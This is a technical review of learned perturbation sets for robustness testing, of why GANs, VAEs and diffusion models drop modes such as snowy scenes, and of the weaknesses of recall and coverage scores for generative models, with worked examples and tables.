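Wong and Kolter state precisely what a search set has to contain. Their generator g takes an original image x and a code z, and returns a changed version of x. It learns from pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a real changed version of x. The learned perturbation set is

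S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

Here ε limits the length of the code instead of the size of the pixel change. They then define two properties.

The necessary subset property holds for a pair if some code of length at most ε gives an image within distance δ of x̃. If the property holds with a small δ, the real change in that pair is neither absent from the model nor outside the permitted codes.

The sufficient likelihood property requires that the model give x̃ at least a certain likelihood, averaged over random codes of length at most ε. This guards against x̃ being too rare, and it also penalises sets that contain too much. Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, explains in a blog post that the set of all possible images would satisfy the necessary subset property perfectly and still be useless.

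Both properties concern a given pair of images. Neither can reveal an unrecorded kind of change, because there is no pair to check.

A conditional VAE learns the set. Its encoder receives both x and x̃ and outputs a Gaussian distribution over codes, and its decoder rebuilds x̃ from x and a code. A separate prior network receives only x and outputs its own Gaussian, which replaces the fixed prior of an ordinary VAE. Training therefore pulls the codes for real changes towards the centre of the prior network's Gaussian. The search then covers a radius ε around that centre, measured in the prior's standard deviations.

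### What the theorem promises

The main theorem turns the two training terms into values of ε and δ. Write e for the average squared error when the decoder rebuilds x̃ from the encoder's codes. Draw a ball around the encoder's centre that holds a share q of its codes, and call the ball's radius r. Some code in the ball must have a squared error of at most e/q, because otherwise the average over all codes would be above e. That code is close to the encoder's centre, but the set S(x) is built around the prior's centre. The Kullback–Leibler divergence limits how far apart the two centres can be, and the theorem adds that distance:

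ε = B × r + √(K₁ + … + K_k), and δ = e/q for the squared error.

Each K is twice the limit on the divergence in one of the k dimensions, and B is a factor of at least 1 that allows for the two bell curves having different widths. With perfect training, the K terms and e go to zero, so ε shrinks to r and δ to zero. Wong and Kolter note that real VAEs may not be able to reach those limits.

The paper's CIFAR-10 model has codes of about 500 numbers, so a ball that holds half of the codes has a radius of about 22. The average divergence on test images was 69.3, which makes the square-root term about 11.8. For a typical pair, the theorem therefore guarantees a good match only within a radius of at least 34. The experiments used a radius of 28 for training and at most 10.2 for the main robustness results. No choice of q brings the guaranteed radius down to 10.2 for such a pair, because the square-root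 term alone is larger.

A tester can measure directly how closely the learned set matches a real image by searching for the code that reproduces it best. For CIFAR-10, the mean squared error was 0.005 on average, or roughly 0.07 per pixel value. Locus Lab argues that the worst loss in the learned set is an upper bound on the worst loss over the observed changes. That is strictly true only if the set contains those images exactly. Otherwise the bound depends on the Lipschitz argument, which for CIFAR-10 needed a generated image within 0.0031 of the real one at every pixel. The measured error of roughly 0.07 is more than 20 times that limit.

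The theorem also does not rule out unrealistic images. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that is zero everywhere except one narrow spike. If the spike narrows fast enough as it gets taller, the function's average goes to zero while its maximum grows without limit. A decoder could similarly have a small average error but produce a terrible image at some code. Their second theorem bounds the average error over random codes, but the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with r and the K terms.

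Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used these learned sets to prove formally that a classifier is right for every code within the radius. They acknowledge that the value of such a proof is limited by the quality of the generator. They add that a failed proof is still useful because a person can inspect the counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. Inspection can reveal that the generator produces unrealistic images, but not that it misses a region, because a missing region yields no counterexample.

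### The corruption experiment

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used 12 kinds of image corruption at their highest severity, including blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. With 50,000 training images, this gave 600,000 pairs. They chose the radius of 28 so that the set would contain the codes of all the corrupted images in a held-out sample. Then they trained classifiers in several ways and attacked each one with 50 gradient steps in the latent space. These are the percentages that each classifier got right:

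| Training | Corrupted images, no attack | Attack, radius 2.7 | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 67.0 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Corrupted images | 87.7 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from the learned set | 90.5 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Attacks within the learned set | 90.3 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Training on attacks helped most at every radius. The paper's text overstates the gain at radius 3.9 by comparing 66% with 17.8% for training on corrupted images. The 17.8% figure is for radius 10.2, and the correct figure at radius 3.9 is 37.2%.

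The three radii are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the lengths of the codes that the encoder gives to corrupted images. The 66.1% is for the middle radius, 3.9, so it covers only half of those codes. According to Wong and Kolter's breakdown by corruption, even a radius of 5 largely leaves out snow, frost, fog, glass blur and elastic distortion. The 66.1% is therefore weak evidence about snow, even though the generator learned to draw it.

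A larger radius is the right remedy here, because a quarter of the codes are longer than 10.2. The longest in Wong and Kolter's statistics was 26.6. Enlarging the radius can only lower the score, since any error that the attack finds within 10.2 also lies within 28. The classifier's accuracy over the full set is therefore at most 55.6%. Wong and Kolter also tried to prove robustness by averaging the classifier's answers over many random codes, but they couldn't certify any image at a radius of 10.2.

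A larger radius can make results harder to interpret, as their lighting experiment shows. There they did report results at the full radius of 17, where the best model labelled the material of 35.4% of pixels correctly, compared with 39.4% at the median radius of 7.35. At 17, some of the attacks cast dark shadows that hid the objects, so part of the drop may come from images in which nobody could identify the material.

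They also tried three kinds of corruption that the training pairs did not include: Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation. The classifier trained on attacks got 89.9% of these images right, almost the same as for the familiar corruptions. This is encouraging for unrecorded changes, but the evidence is limited because the training pairs already included four other kinds of blur, and the 89.9% is an average over given images, with no search for the worst case.

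Wong and Kolter warned in the first version of their paper, from 2020, that learned perturbation sets could give people a false sense of robustness. The final version, published in 2021, has the same accuracy figures and the same slip in the text, but omits the section with the warning.

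## Why GANs, VAEs and diffusion models leave regions out

A generator can fail to draw snow even when thousands of its training photographs show it. The cause may be the training loss, the discriminator, or the shape of the function that turns codes into images. A tester who chooses settings that make the images look better can also stop a trained generator from drawing snow.

### What training minimises

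Write p(x) for the probability of an input x in the real data and q(x) for its probability in the generator's output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two has two forms:

forward: KL(p‖q) = the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over real data

reverse: KL(q‖p) = the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over generated data

Both divergences are zero if p and q are the same. If the generator never produces snow, the forward divergence is infinite. The reverse divergence hardly changes, because it averages over generated images, none of which show snow. The reverse divergence becomes infinite if the generator produces something that the real data never contain.

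*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, illustrates the difference by fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Suppose half the data lie around −4 and half around +4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curve with the lowest forward divergence is centred at 0 and has a standard deviation of 4.1. It covers both peaks but produces values near 0 about 720 times as often as they occur in the data. The curve with the lowest reverse divergence sits almost exactly on one peak and leaves out the other. The forward divergence is 0.72 for the wide curve and 15.3 for the narrow one, while the reverse divergence is 2.10 for the wide curve and 0.69 for the narrow one.

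Maximum likelihood training makes the training examples as probable as possible under the model, which amounts to minimising the forward divergence. VAEs do this approximately. In a GAN, the best possible discriminator gives each image the score D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Against that discriminator, the original GAN loss comes down to the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q.

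Most people train the generator with a different loss, −log D, because the original loss gives almost no gradient while the discriminator easily rejects the generator's images. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) shows that training with this loss minimises 4 KL(m‖p), a softened version of the reverse divergence.

For a generator that makes a single mistake and is otherwise perfect, the values are:

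| Divergence | Generator drops snow, 1% of the data | 1% of its output is unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (maximum likelihood) | infinite | 0.010 |
| Reverse KL | 0.010 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon (original GAN loss) | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| Softened reverse KL (usual GAN loss) | 0.0062 | infinite |

The usual GAN loss has almost no penalty for dropping the snow, but an unlimited penalty for producing impossible streets. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) attributes mode collapse to this imbalance. Mode collapse is the extreme form of mode dropping, in which hardly any variety is left.

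### Objections to the divergence explanation

The tutorial rejects this explanation because GANs trained to minimise the forward divergence still produced only a few modes. The reverse divergence also doesn't favour few modes in general. If the model in the two-peak example could use two bell curves, it would cover both peaks under either divergence. GANs often produce fewer modes than their capacity allows, so the tutorial attributes the missing modes to a defect in the training procedure.

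Results from later experiments are mixed. *A Unified f-divergence Framework Generalizing VAE and GAN* (2022) trained the same kind of model on handwritten digits with two divergences. The Jensen–Shannon version produced only two distinct digits, while the KL version produced all of them. *Bidirectional Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Gradient Estimation* (2020) also found that the forward divergence captured more modes on a toy dataset. But on the 1,000 combinations of three stacked digits, a GAN trained to minimise this divergence produced 466 of them on average, with very large variation, while a standard GAN produced 954. The standard GAN in *PacGAN* produced about 79 of the same 1,000, so the details of the network and its training can matter more than the divergence.

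Li and Malik (2018) raise a more basic problem in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*. Training uses a finite set of photographs instead of the true distribution. Against that set, the reverse divergence is infinite for any generator that produces a new image, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum, log 2, for any generator whose output varies continuously. Neither divergence could then be used to tell a better generator from a worse one, so the table above describes an idealised GAN with unlimited data.

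The most direct evidence against the divergence account comes from Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*. They kept the −log D loss and the Gaussian codes but removed most of the randomness from training by fixing one code for each of 12,800 training images and computing each update from 3,200 images. They then measured the average pixel difference, on a scale from 0 to 255, between real images and their closest generated images. On CIFAR-10 the difference was 4.88, compared with 29.49 when each update used only 50 images. For the worst 5% of real images, it was 7.39, compared with 50.89.

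The usual loss therefore doesn't force a GAN to drop modes. But this GAN had nearly memorised its training images. When Yazici and colleagues added noise to the fixed codes, the average difference rose to 32.16 even with the large updates. Ordinary training draws new codes every time, so the noisy version is probably closer to what a tester would use.

### A discriminator can be too small to notice

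Even a GAN with the right loss depends on its discriminator to detect a lack of variety. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, studied discriminators with k adjustable weights. The neural net distance is the largest amount by which any such discriminator's average score on real images exceeds its average score on generated images.

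Now suppose that a generator has stored m random real images and produces nothing else. Arora and colleagues proved that the neural net distance between its output and the full distribution is very likely to be at most ε once m exceeds roughly

k log(k/ε)/ε²,

leaving out constants and a smoothness term.

The proof uses the same reasoning as an opinion poll. For one fixed discriminator, the average score on m random images is probably close to the average on all real images, and the chance of an error above ε shrinks exponentially as mε² grows. The number of meaningfully different discriminators grows exponentially with k. Once mε² is large enough compared with k, the two averages are close for every discriminator at once, so none can tell the m stored images from the full distribution. An unlimited discriminator could separate the two perfectly whenever the real distribution is continuous.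 More real photographs don't help the small discriminator, because it is limited by its size.

The result shows that a GAN can satisfy its discriminator while lacking very rare things, but it doesn't predict the loss of a mode as common as snow. With a million weights and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives more than 100 million stored images, about one in a hundred of which would show snow.

Suppose snow makes up 1% of the data, and a generator leaves it out but otherwise gets the proportions right. The average scores that a discriminator with outputs between 0 and 1 gives to real and generated data then differ by at most 0.01, however large the discriminator is. Training that stops at a difference of 0.01 can therefore leave all the snow out. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) proves that for some classes of discriminator, the largest such difference is zero only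 if the two distributions are identical. That result is compatible with this point and the previous one, because real training stops at a small difference rather than at zero.

### Separate clusters and continuous generators

A neural network generator is normally a continuous function, so a small change to the code makes a small change to the image. The Gaussian codes form one connected set, and a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set. So if a generator can produce both a cat and a bird, it must also be able to produce a chain of images between them, and some of those images will show neither.

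*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) gives a minimal example. The real data are always −2 or +2, and the generator's input, called the code, is a random number between −1 and 1. Any continuous generator that produces both values must also produce everything in between. If its output can change at most L times as fast as its code, at least 2/L of its output is unrealistic, which is 10% when L is 20. To avoid unrealistic output entirely, the generator must produce one of the two real values and leave out the other.

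Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, extended the argument to noisy data. They compare superlevel sets, which are the sets of points where the probability density is at least some threshold. If the classes are far enough apart relative to the noise, there is a threshold λ* at which the data's superlevel set includes all the underlying classes and no connected piece of it contains more than one.

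Their Theorem 2 covers a continuous generator whose codes come from a mixture of n_Z Gaussians, for data that lie on n_X separate pieces. If n_Z is smaller than n_X, the superlevel sets of the data and the generator at λ* (the regions where each has a density of at least λ*) have different numbers of connected pieces. Corollary 1 adds that the generator then has a density of at least λ* at some point where the data density is below λ*. Neither result implies that the generator leaves out any real point.

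The theorem also appears to require a limit on the generator's slope. In the two-peak example, a continuous function can turn a single bell curve into exactly the right two-peaked distribution if its slope reaches about 3,000 at the centre. Continuity alone rules out a perfect match only when the real data have nothing between the clusters.

Jang and colleagues tested the idea on three patterns in the plane: two interlocking half-circles, three spiral arms, and two concentric circles. They took 1,000 points from each curve and added a little noise. Their generator was Real NVP, a reversible network that gives every output exactly one code, which makes the density of its outputs easy to compute. When the codes came from one fewer Gaussian than there were curves, bridges appeared between the curves at a density threshold of 0.01. With one Gaussian per curve and separate training for each, the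 curves generally stayed apart.

They then tried a defence that replaces each input with the nearest point the generator can produce before classifying it. They moved points 0.2 away from their curves and measured how far from the original positions the defence put them:

| Pattern | Average error, one Gaussian too few | Average error, one Gaussian per curve |
|---|---|---|
| Half-circles | 0.647 | 0.148 |
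| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

The second version also started a search on every curve, so better starting points explain some of the improvement. In the first version, some searches ended on the wrong curve or between curves. A worst-case search moves through the latent space in a similar way and could get stuck for the same reasons. Real NVP trains by maximum likelihood, which minimizes the forward divergence, so we would expect it to form these bridges between curves rather than miss curves.

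### How avoiding unrealistic images leads to dropping

A GAN's discriminator penalises images that fall between clusters, but a generator that covers every cluster must produce some of them. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth et al., 2020) calculates how many. Suppose two equally common clusters are a distance D apart, and the generator's output changes at most L times as fast as its code. If the generator samples both clusters equally, its precision (the share of generated samples that resemble real data) can be at most 64% when D equals L, and at most 96% when D is a tenth of L. A generator that drops one cluster can reach 100%.

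The limit gets stricter as the number of clusters grows. For M equally common clusters, all covered, and codes divided evenly among them, the precision is at most

((1 + x²)/x²) × e^(−ε²/2 − εx),

where ε = D/(2L) and x is the value that a standard Gaussian number exceeds with probability 1/M. With D equal to L, that gives 75% for 10 clusters, 33% for 100 and 21% for 1,000. Covering another cluster means more unrealistic images, and dropping one makes the discriminator's job harder.

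Khayatkhoei and colleagues argue that training may therefore settle on a generator that has lost some clusters wholly or in part. This account of mode dropping is plausible, but their example only partly supports it. In all five runs on data made of separate line segments, a GAN joined the segments with unrealistic points, along a route that kept the unrealistic area small. The route shows the pressure to avoid such points, but the GAN didn't drop segments.

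A steeper generator would reduce this trade-off. But limiting a network's slope is a common way to keep GAN training stable, and Salmona and colleagues point out that this makes separate clusters harder to fit.

### Blur and misplaced codes in VAEs

A VAE has to reconstruct every training image, so it can't reduce its loss by ignoring the snowy ones. Li and Malik argue that maximum likelihood effectively rules out mode dropping, because the likelihood is a product over all training examples and one tiny factor makes the whole product small. Their argument applies to the probabilities the model assigns to the training images, but testers use the decoder's output without the pixel noise, and that output may not look like those images.

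Blur is the main reason for the difference. Most image VAEs measure reconstruction error as the squared difference between pixels. If the same code could stand for several images, the decoder minimizes this error by returning their average. For two equally likely values of −4 and +4, the best output is 0, which matches neither. In a street scene, scattered snowflakes could become a faint grey haze, and a classifier that fails because of sharp flakes may still classify the hazy image correctly.

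The other problem is that the codes used in training differ from those used in testing. Together, the codes of all the real images should fill the standard bell curve, but the loss only penalises each image's codes for being far from the centre, and balances that penalty against the rebuilding error. According to the tutorial, if the assumed distribution of codes is too simple, a VAE can learn the wrong distribution even with unlimited data and perfect training.

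Suppose the encoder places snowy streets around 5 for the first number in the code, with a standard deviation of 1. This adds a penalty of 5²/2 = 12.5 to the loss for each snowy image, or 0.125 averaged over all images if 1% show snow. If the VAE instead reconstructs a snowy street as a bare one, with 1,000 pixel values wrong by 0.3, the error adds 4,500 to the loss for that image, assuming pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The VAE's loss is therefore lower if it learns the snow, even if that means placing it far from the centre.

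If snow makes up 1% of the real data but the decoder produces it only when the code's first number exceeds 4, random codes from the bell curve will produce snow about once in 32,000 samples. Limits on the code can then keep a search from reaching it, as they did for much of the snow and frost in Wong and Kolter's experiment. The decoder also gets no training on parts of the bell curve where no real image has its code, so a search there may return nonsense.

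### Why diffusion models cover more

A diffusion network learns to predict the noise added to real images. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over all training images and noise levels. The best prediction corresponds to an average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. With suitable weights on the noise levels, the loss gives a lower bound on the likelihood of the data, which connects it to the forward divergence.

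A diffusion network that made the best possible prediction at every noise level would reproduce the data distribution, including the right share of snowy photographs. A network that steered noisy versions of those photographs towards bare streets would have a higher loss. Training uses no discriminator, so dropping a mode brings no advantage.

Salmona and colleagues found in their experiments that diffusion models didn't share the difficulty that GANs and VAEs have with separate clusters. A likely reason is that diffusion models generate samples in many steps, and the slope of the whole process can be as large as the product of the slopes of its steps. Fifty steps that each stretch distances by 17.4% can together stretch them about 3,000-fold, which is roughly the slope needed in the two-peak example.

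The network can still learn rare data poorly, because snow has only about 1% of the weight in the average loss. It also gets little training on noisy inputs from sparse parts of the data, so its predictions are probably least reliable there. A few bad predictions early in sampling can turn what was becoming a snowy scene into an ordinary street.

The training set also limits how varied a generator's output is. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) compared generated images with real images the generators had not been trained on. It used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a sample contains. On three large image collections, the real images scored higher than equal-sized samples from every generator tested, including diffusion models. Farnia and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on 70,000, 35,000 and 17,500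 photographs of faces. The less data it had, the less varied its output was. The same was true of a GAN trained on between 100,000 and a million ImageNet photographs.

A larger random sample provably has a higher expected log Vendi score, so a finite training set tends to be less varied than the world it came from. This can explain only part of the gap, because a generator can also lose variety that its training set has. The effect is strongest for very rare things. Something that appears in one photograph in a million has a 90% chance of being absent from a training set of 100,000.

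### What guidance removes

Most people who use a diffusion model don't sample from it as trained. They add guidance, which pushes the image towards a chosen label or prompt at each step. Classifier guidance uses a separate classifier for this. As Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, write it, the target becomes proportional to

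(probability of x given the label) × (classifier's confidence in the label given x)^s,

where s is the strength of the guidance. The formula applies to the noisy image at each step, but its effect is easiest to follow on finished images.

Suppose 1% of streets are snowy, and the guiding classifier gives the label "street" a probability of 99% for a bare street but only 50% for a snowy one. If the sampler followed the formula exactly, snow would appear in about one image in 1,500 at a guidance strength of 4 and one in 92,000 at a strength of 10.

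Guidance is particularly bad for a worst-case search because it removes the images that a classifier is unsure about. If the tested model has trouble with the same images, many of its errors will be in the missing region.

Singh and colleagues reversed the classifier guidance, so that it steered sampling away from typical images of the class, and added a second guidance term to keep the images realistic. As they strengthened the reversed guidance, recall (the share of real data that the generator can produce) rose, but the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images as a group are from real ones, got worse. They changed only the sampling, so the model could already produce some of the images that ordinary guidance had made rare.

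Classifier-free guidance, which most text-to-image models use, needs no separate classifier. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler combines them:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + λ × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt).

At λ = 0 the sampler ignores the prompt, and at λ = 1 it follows the prompt as the network learned to. Larger values exaggerate the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that difference points in the direction in which the prompt becomes more probable given the image, so it guides the sampler as a classifier would. *Generative Models* (2026), a review, notes that the resulting images match the prompt better but vary less.

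*Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) measured this on ImageNet classes with an early version of Stable Diffusion. Recall and the Vendi score fell as the guidance strength rose from 3.5 to 7.5. Choosing the starting noise to promote variety raised both scores at every strength. So the model could still produce some of the lost images, though strong guidance had made them rare or hard to reach, and a search over starting noise might recover them.

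The timing of guidance also affects how varied the images are. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that strong guidance in the early steps reduces variety in the overall scene, and strong guidance in the late steps reduces variety in the details. For one prompt about a futuristic city, the mean squared difference between images was 0.0103 with constant guidance and 0.0025 with guidance that was strongest late, and the flying cars in the late-guidance images were almost identical. This is only one prompt, but a driving test that depends on unusual vehicles could lose the same kind of variation. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) found that guiding only for a limited interval preserved more variety than guiding throughout.

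Lower guidance doesn't always give higher recall. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) generated mountain landscapes at various guidance strengths and compared them with a reference set that the same model generated at a strength of 5. Recall peaked at 5 because the reference set came from that setting. At lower strengths, the scenery was more varied, but the images matched the prompt less well. A tester using such a reference would find nothing missing at a strength of 5, even if the model never generated snow.

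Better guidance methods can also reduce the loss. On CIFAR-10, *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a method that produced the requested class more often than classifier guidance did, with recall slightly above classifier guidance's 0.430. Its recall was 22% higher than that of another method that needs no extra training. All three methods use guidance, so the comparison doesn't show how much variety the unguided model would have had.

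### Truncation and distillation

Truncation also removes variety from a GAN, and its effect depends heavily on the length of the code. If a tester keeps only codes whose numbers all lie between −2 and 2, 63% of random ten-number codes pass, but only 0.26% of 128-number codes do. The loss of images may be much smaller, because many different codes produce nearly the same picture. Tanielian and colleagues instead discard codes at which the generator's output changes fastest, since those tend to produce the unrealistic images between clusters. One advantage for testers is that this rule doesn't exclude an image merely because its code is far from the centre.

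Distillation trains a second model, the student, to reproduce in one or a few steps what a diffusion model does in many. This makes a search much faster, because the search must generate a new image each time it changes the code. But the student can lose coverage. If its training examples come from a guided model, it learns from images that guidance has already made less varied. A one-step student, like a GAN, maps noise to images with a single function, so the same limits on slope apply to it. If its developers train it with a discriminator, training also favors dropping modes, as it does in GANs.

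Singh and colleagues report that, on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, distilled models had moderate recall but a clearly worse FID than the full diffusion model. On that evidence, distillation doesn't cause a collapse in variety. But recall over all of ImageNet would hardly change if a distilled model lost a mode containing 1% of the data.

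## Recall and coverage scores and their errors

Recall is the usual measure of how much of the real data a generator can produce. Its exact definition is a probability. Draw an input x at random from the real data. Then

recall = the probability that x lies in the support of the generator's distribution.

The generator's support is the set of points around which every ball, however small, has a nonzero chance of containing a generated sample. If snow makes up 1% of street scenes and the generator never produces it, recall is 0.99. If the generator can produce every kind of snowy street, but does so only once in a billion draws, recall is 1. By this definition, a region lowers recall only if the generator never produces it.

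A tester cannot compute this number directly from finite sets of real and generated images. The definition is also too strict, because a generator that made every image slightly too bright could have a recall of zero even though its images would work well for testing. Practical scores therefore count a real image as covered if some generated image is close enough, and they differ mainly in what counts as close enough.

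### The precision–recall curve

Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues proposed a fuller description in 2018, which takes account of how often the generator produces things as well as whether it can. Write p for the real distribution and q for the generator's. A pair of numbers (α, β) is achievable if there is some third distribution μ for which

q ≥ αμ and p ≥ βμ everywhere.

α is a precision and β is a recall. The condition means that μ can account for a share α of the generator's output and a share β of the real data at the same time. The precision–recall curve is the outer edge of all achievable pairs of α and β. The highest β on the curve is recall as defined above, and the highest α is the matching precision.

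Suppose 1% of real images contain snow, but the generator produces snow only once in a million images and otherwise gets the proportions right. Its curve reaches a recall of 1, but only at a precision of 0.0001, because μ must contain 1% snow to account for all the real data, and the generator produces a ten-thousandth of that. At a precision of 1, its recall is 0.99. For a generator that never produces snow, the curve stops at a recall of 0.99. The two curves look different only where precision is below about 0.001, and few people would examine that part of the graph.

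Sajjadi and colleagues estimated the curve by sorting all the images into clusters and comparing how many real and generated images fell into each. Most people have since preferred to report only the two end values. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* points out that this loses information, because both end values can be 1 for two very different distributions with the same support.

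### Scores that use nearest neighbours

The two best-known scores measure distances between images. Pixels can change a great deal while the scene stays the same, so the tester first runs each image through a feature extractor, usually a network already trained to recognise objects, and keeps a list of numbers from inside it. The large version of DINOv2, for example, gives a list of 1,024 numbers for each image. Images with similar lists count as close together, and every later step uses only these lists.

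Write r₁ to r_N for the features of the real images and f₁ to f_M for those of the generated images. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues published the most common recall score in 2019. It draws a ball around each generated image that reaches as far as its k-th nearest generated neighbour. Then

nearest-neighbour recall = the share of real images r_i that lie in the ball of at least one generated image f_j.

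Naeem, Oh and colleagues turned this round in 2020. Their score, Coverage, draws the balls around the real images, each reaching as far as the k-th nearest real neighbour:

Coverage = the share of real images r_i whose own ball contains at least one generated image f_j.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, with k = 3. Naeem and colleagues used 10,000 of each and k = 5, which they chose so that a perfect generator would have a Coverage above 0.95. It falls short of 1 by chance. If real and generated images come from the same distribution, each of a real image's nearest neighbours is equally likely to be real or generated. The nearest five are all real about one time in 32, and the ball then contains no generated image, so a perfect generator has a Coverage of about 0.97.

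The choice of extractor can change how models rank. *TopP&R* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2023) ranked six GANs by Coverage combined with a matching precision score, and a different GAN came first under each of three extractors.

### One stray image

An example with k = 1 shows why it matters where the balls are. The real data are six points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. The first three represent bare streets and the last three snowy ones. The generator's points are at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so it produces no snowy streets.

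Each generated point is 0.5 from its nearest generated neighbour, so the balls around the three generated points run from 0 to 1, 0.5 to 1.5 and 1 to 2. Together they contain the real points 0, 1 and 2, so nearest-neighbour recall is 3/6, or 0.5. For Coverage, each real point is 1 away from its nearest real neighbour. The balls around 0, 1 and 2 contain generated points and those around 10, 11 and 12 do not, so Coverage is also 0.5, and both scores are correct.

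Now the generator produces one more point, at 20, which resembles nothing in the real data. Its nearest generated neighbour is at 1.5, so its ball has a radius of 18.5 and runs from 1.5 to 38.5. All the snowy points are inside that ball, so recall rises to 1.0. Coverage stays at 0.5 because the balls around the real points haven't changed and none of them reaches 20.

The same thing happens with more realistic numbers of dimensions. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) compared 25,000 real points with 25,000 generated ones in 32 dimensions. They placed one bad point among the generated ones and gradually moved the rest away from the real data. Recall should have dropped and stayed low, but it rose again when those points were farthest away. As the bad point's neighbours moved away, its ball grew until it covered the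 real data.

Errors in this direction are more dangerous for robustness testing. GANs occasionally produce malformed images, and a few of these can hide a missing region from this score.

### Thinned modes still count as covered

Even with the balls placed around real images, Coverage can miss the under-representation of one kind of image. If the generator produces points at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 11, only one generated point in six is snowy, compared with half of the real data. Coverage is still 1.0, because the generated point at 11 falls inside the balls around the real snowy points at 10, 11 and 12. Recall is also 1.0, because that generated point is 9 away from its nearest generated neighbour, so its own ball has a radius of 9 and contains all three real snowy points.

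Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, tested this on handwritten digits. They generated 1,000 images of each digit, then replaced each image of the digits 1 to 9 with an image of 0 with some probability. At a probability of 0.9, only about 100 images of each digit from 1 to 9 remained in the set of 10,000, and the rest were images of 0. Standard recall did not change until the probability reached 1, when only images of 0 were left.

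Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on seven clusters of points in 64 dimensions, with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated points. They moved generated points from six clusters simultaneously into the seventh. Recall did not change, and Coverage fell much more slowly than the clusters emptied. They got much the same result when they thinned nine of ten classes of ImageNet photographs.

Whether ignoring rarity is a fault depends on how the tester searches. A search that follows a gradient may reach snow even if random draws almost never produce it, so a score that ignores rarity is roughly right for that search. A tester who relies on random draws needs a score that falls as a mode gets rarer. But the high scores in these tests are weak evidence even for a gradient search. The single point at 11 made the whole snowy cluster count as covered, and one generated picture of light snow could likewise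 make blizzards count as covered.

### Thirty sanity checks

*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) collected the known failures of such scores and turned them into automatic tests. The tests used artificial data for which the correct behavior of a score is known, such as two Gaussian clouds moving apart. The 14 experiments gave 30 pass-or-fail verdicts for each score, because most experiments tested more than one requirement. For example, one requirement might be that the score decreases as the clouds move apart, and another that it is within 0.05 of 1 when they coincide. Most experiments were repeated with different numbers of dimensions, and a score had to pass in all of them.

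These are the results for the six recall-type scores:

| Score | When a real image counts as covered | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour recall | It lies in the ball of a generated image | 9 | 21 |
| Coverage | Its own ball contains a generated image | 13 | 17 |
| Recall Cover | Its own ball contains several generated images | 13 | 17 |
| Symmetric recall | The score is the lower of recall and Coverage | 9 | 21 |
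| Probabilistic recall | It gets partial credit, which shrinks with distance from generated images | 10 | 20 |
| Integrated β-recall | Its own ball contains one of the more typical generated images | 9 | 21 |

Alaa and colleagues introduced integrated β-recall. Let R(β) be the fraction of real images covered by the most typical fraction β of generated images. If the real and generated distributions match, R(β) equals β for every β. The score is 1 minus twice the average gap between R(β) and β, so a generator that produces images in the wrong proportions scores lower.

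Precision-type scores did somewhat better, but the best of them still failed 12 of its 30 checks.

All six recall-type scores failed a test that varied the number of points. The real and generated data filled two cubes that shared a fifth of their volume, so the correct score was 0.2. None of the scores came near 0.2, and none stabilized once both sets had more than 1,000 points. Many were still changing at around 10,000. A recall of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many images were used to compute it.

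A score can also pass a check without being very sensitive. Coverage passed the check in which nine of ten clusters thin out together, although Kim and colleagues found that it reacts slowly. To pass, a score had to fall by only 0.1 by the time the nine clusters had lost 95% of their points, whereas a score that fell in proportion would have dropped by about 0.85.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that a tester can't use any of these scores to judge whether a generator is good, as opposed to better than another. They answer three objections. The first is that artificial data are unrealistic. They reply that simple data isolate one property at a time, and that a score that fails on simple data is unlikely to do better on photographs. Second, they accept that some checks may be irrelevant or badly designed, but argue that a great many would have to be bad before any score passed nearly all the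 rest. Third, they agree that an imperfect score can be useful, but say users have to know where it fails, because a real dataset may contain several of the failure cases at once and any one of them can spoil the result.

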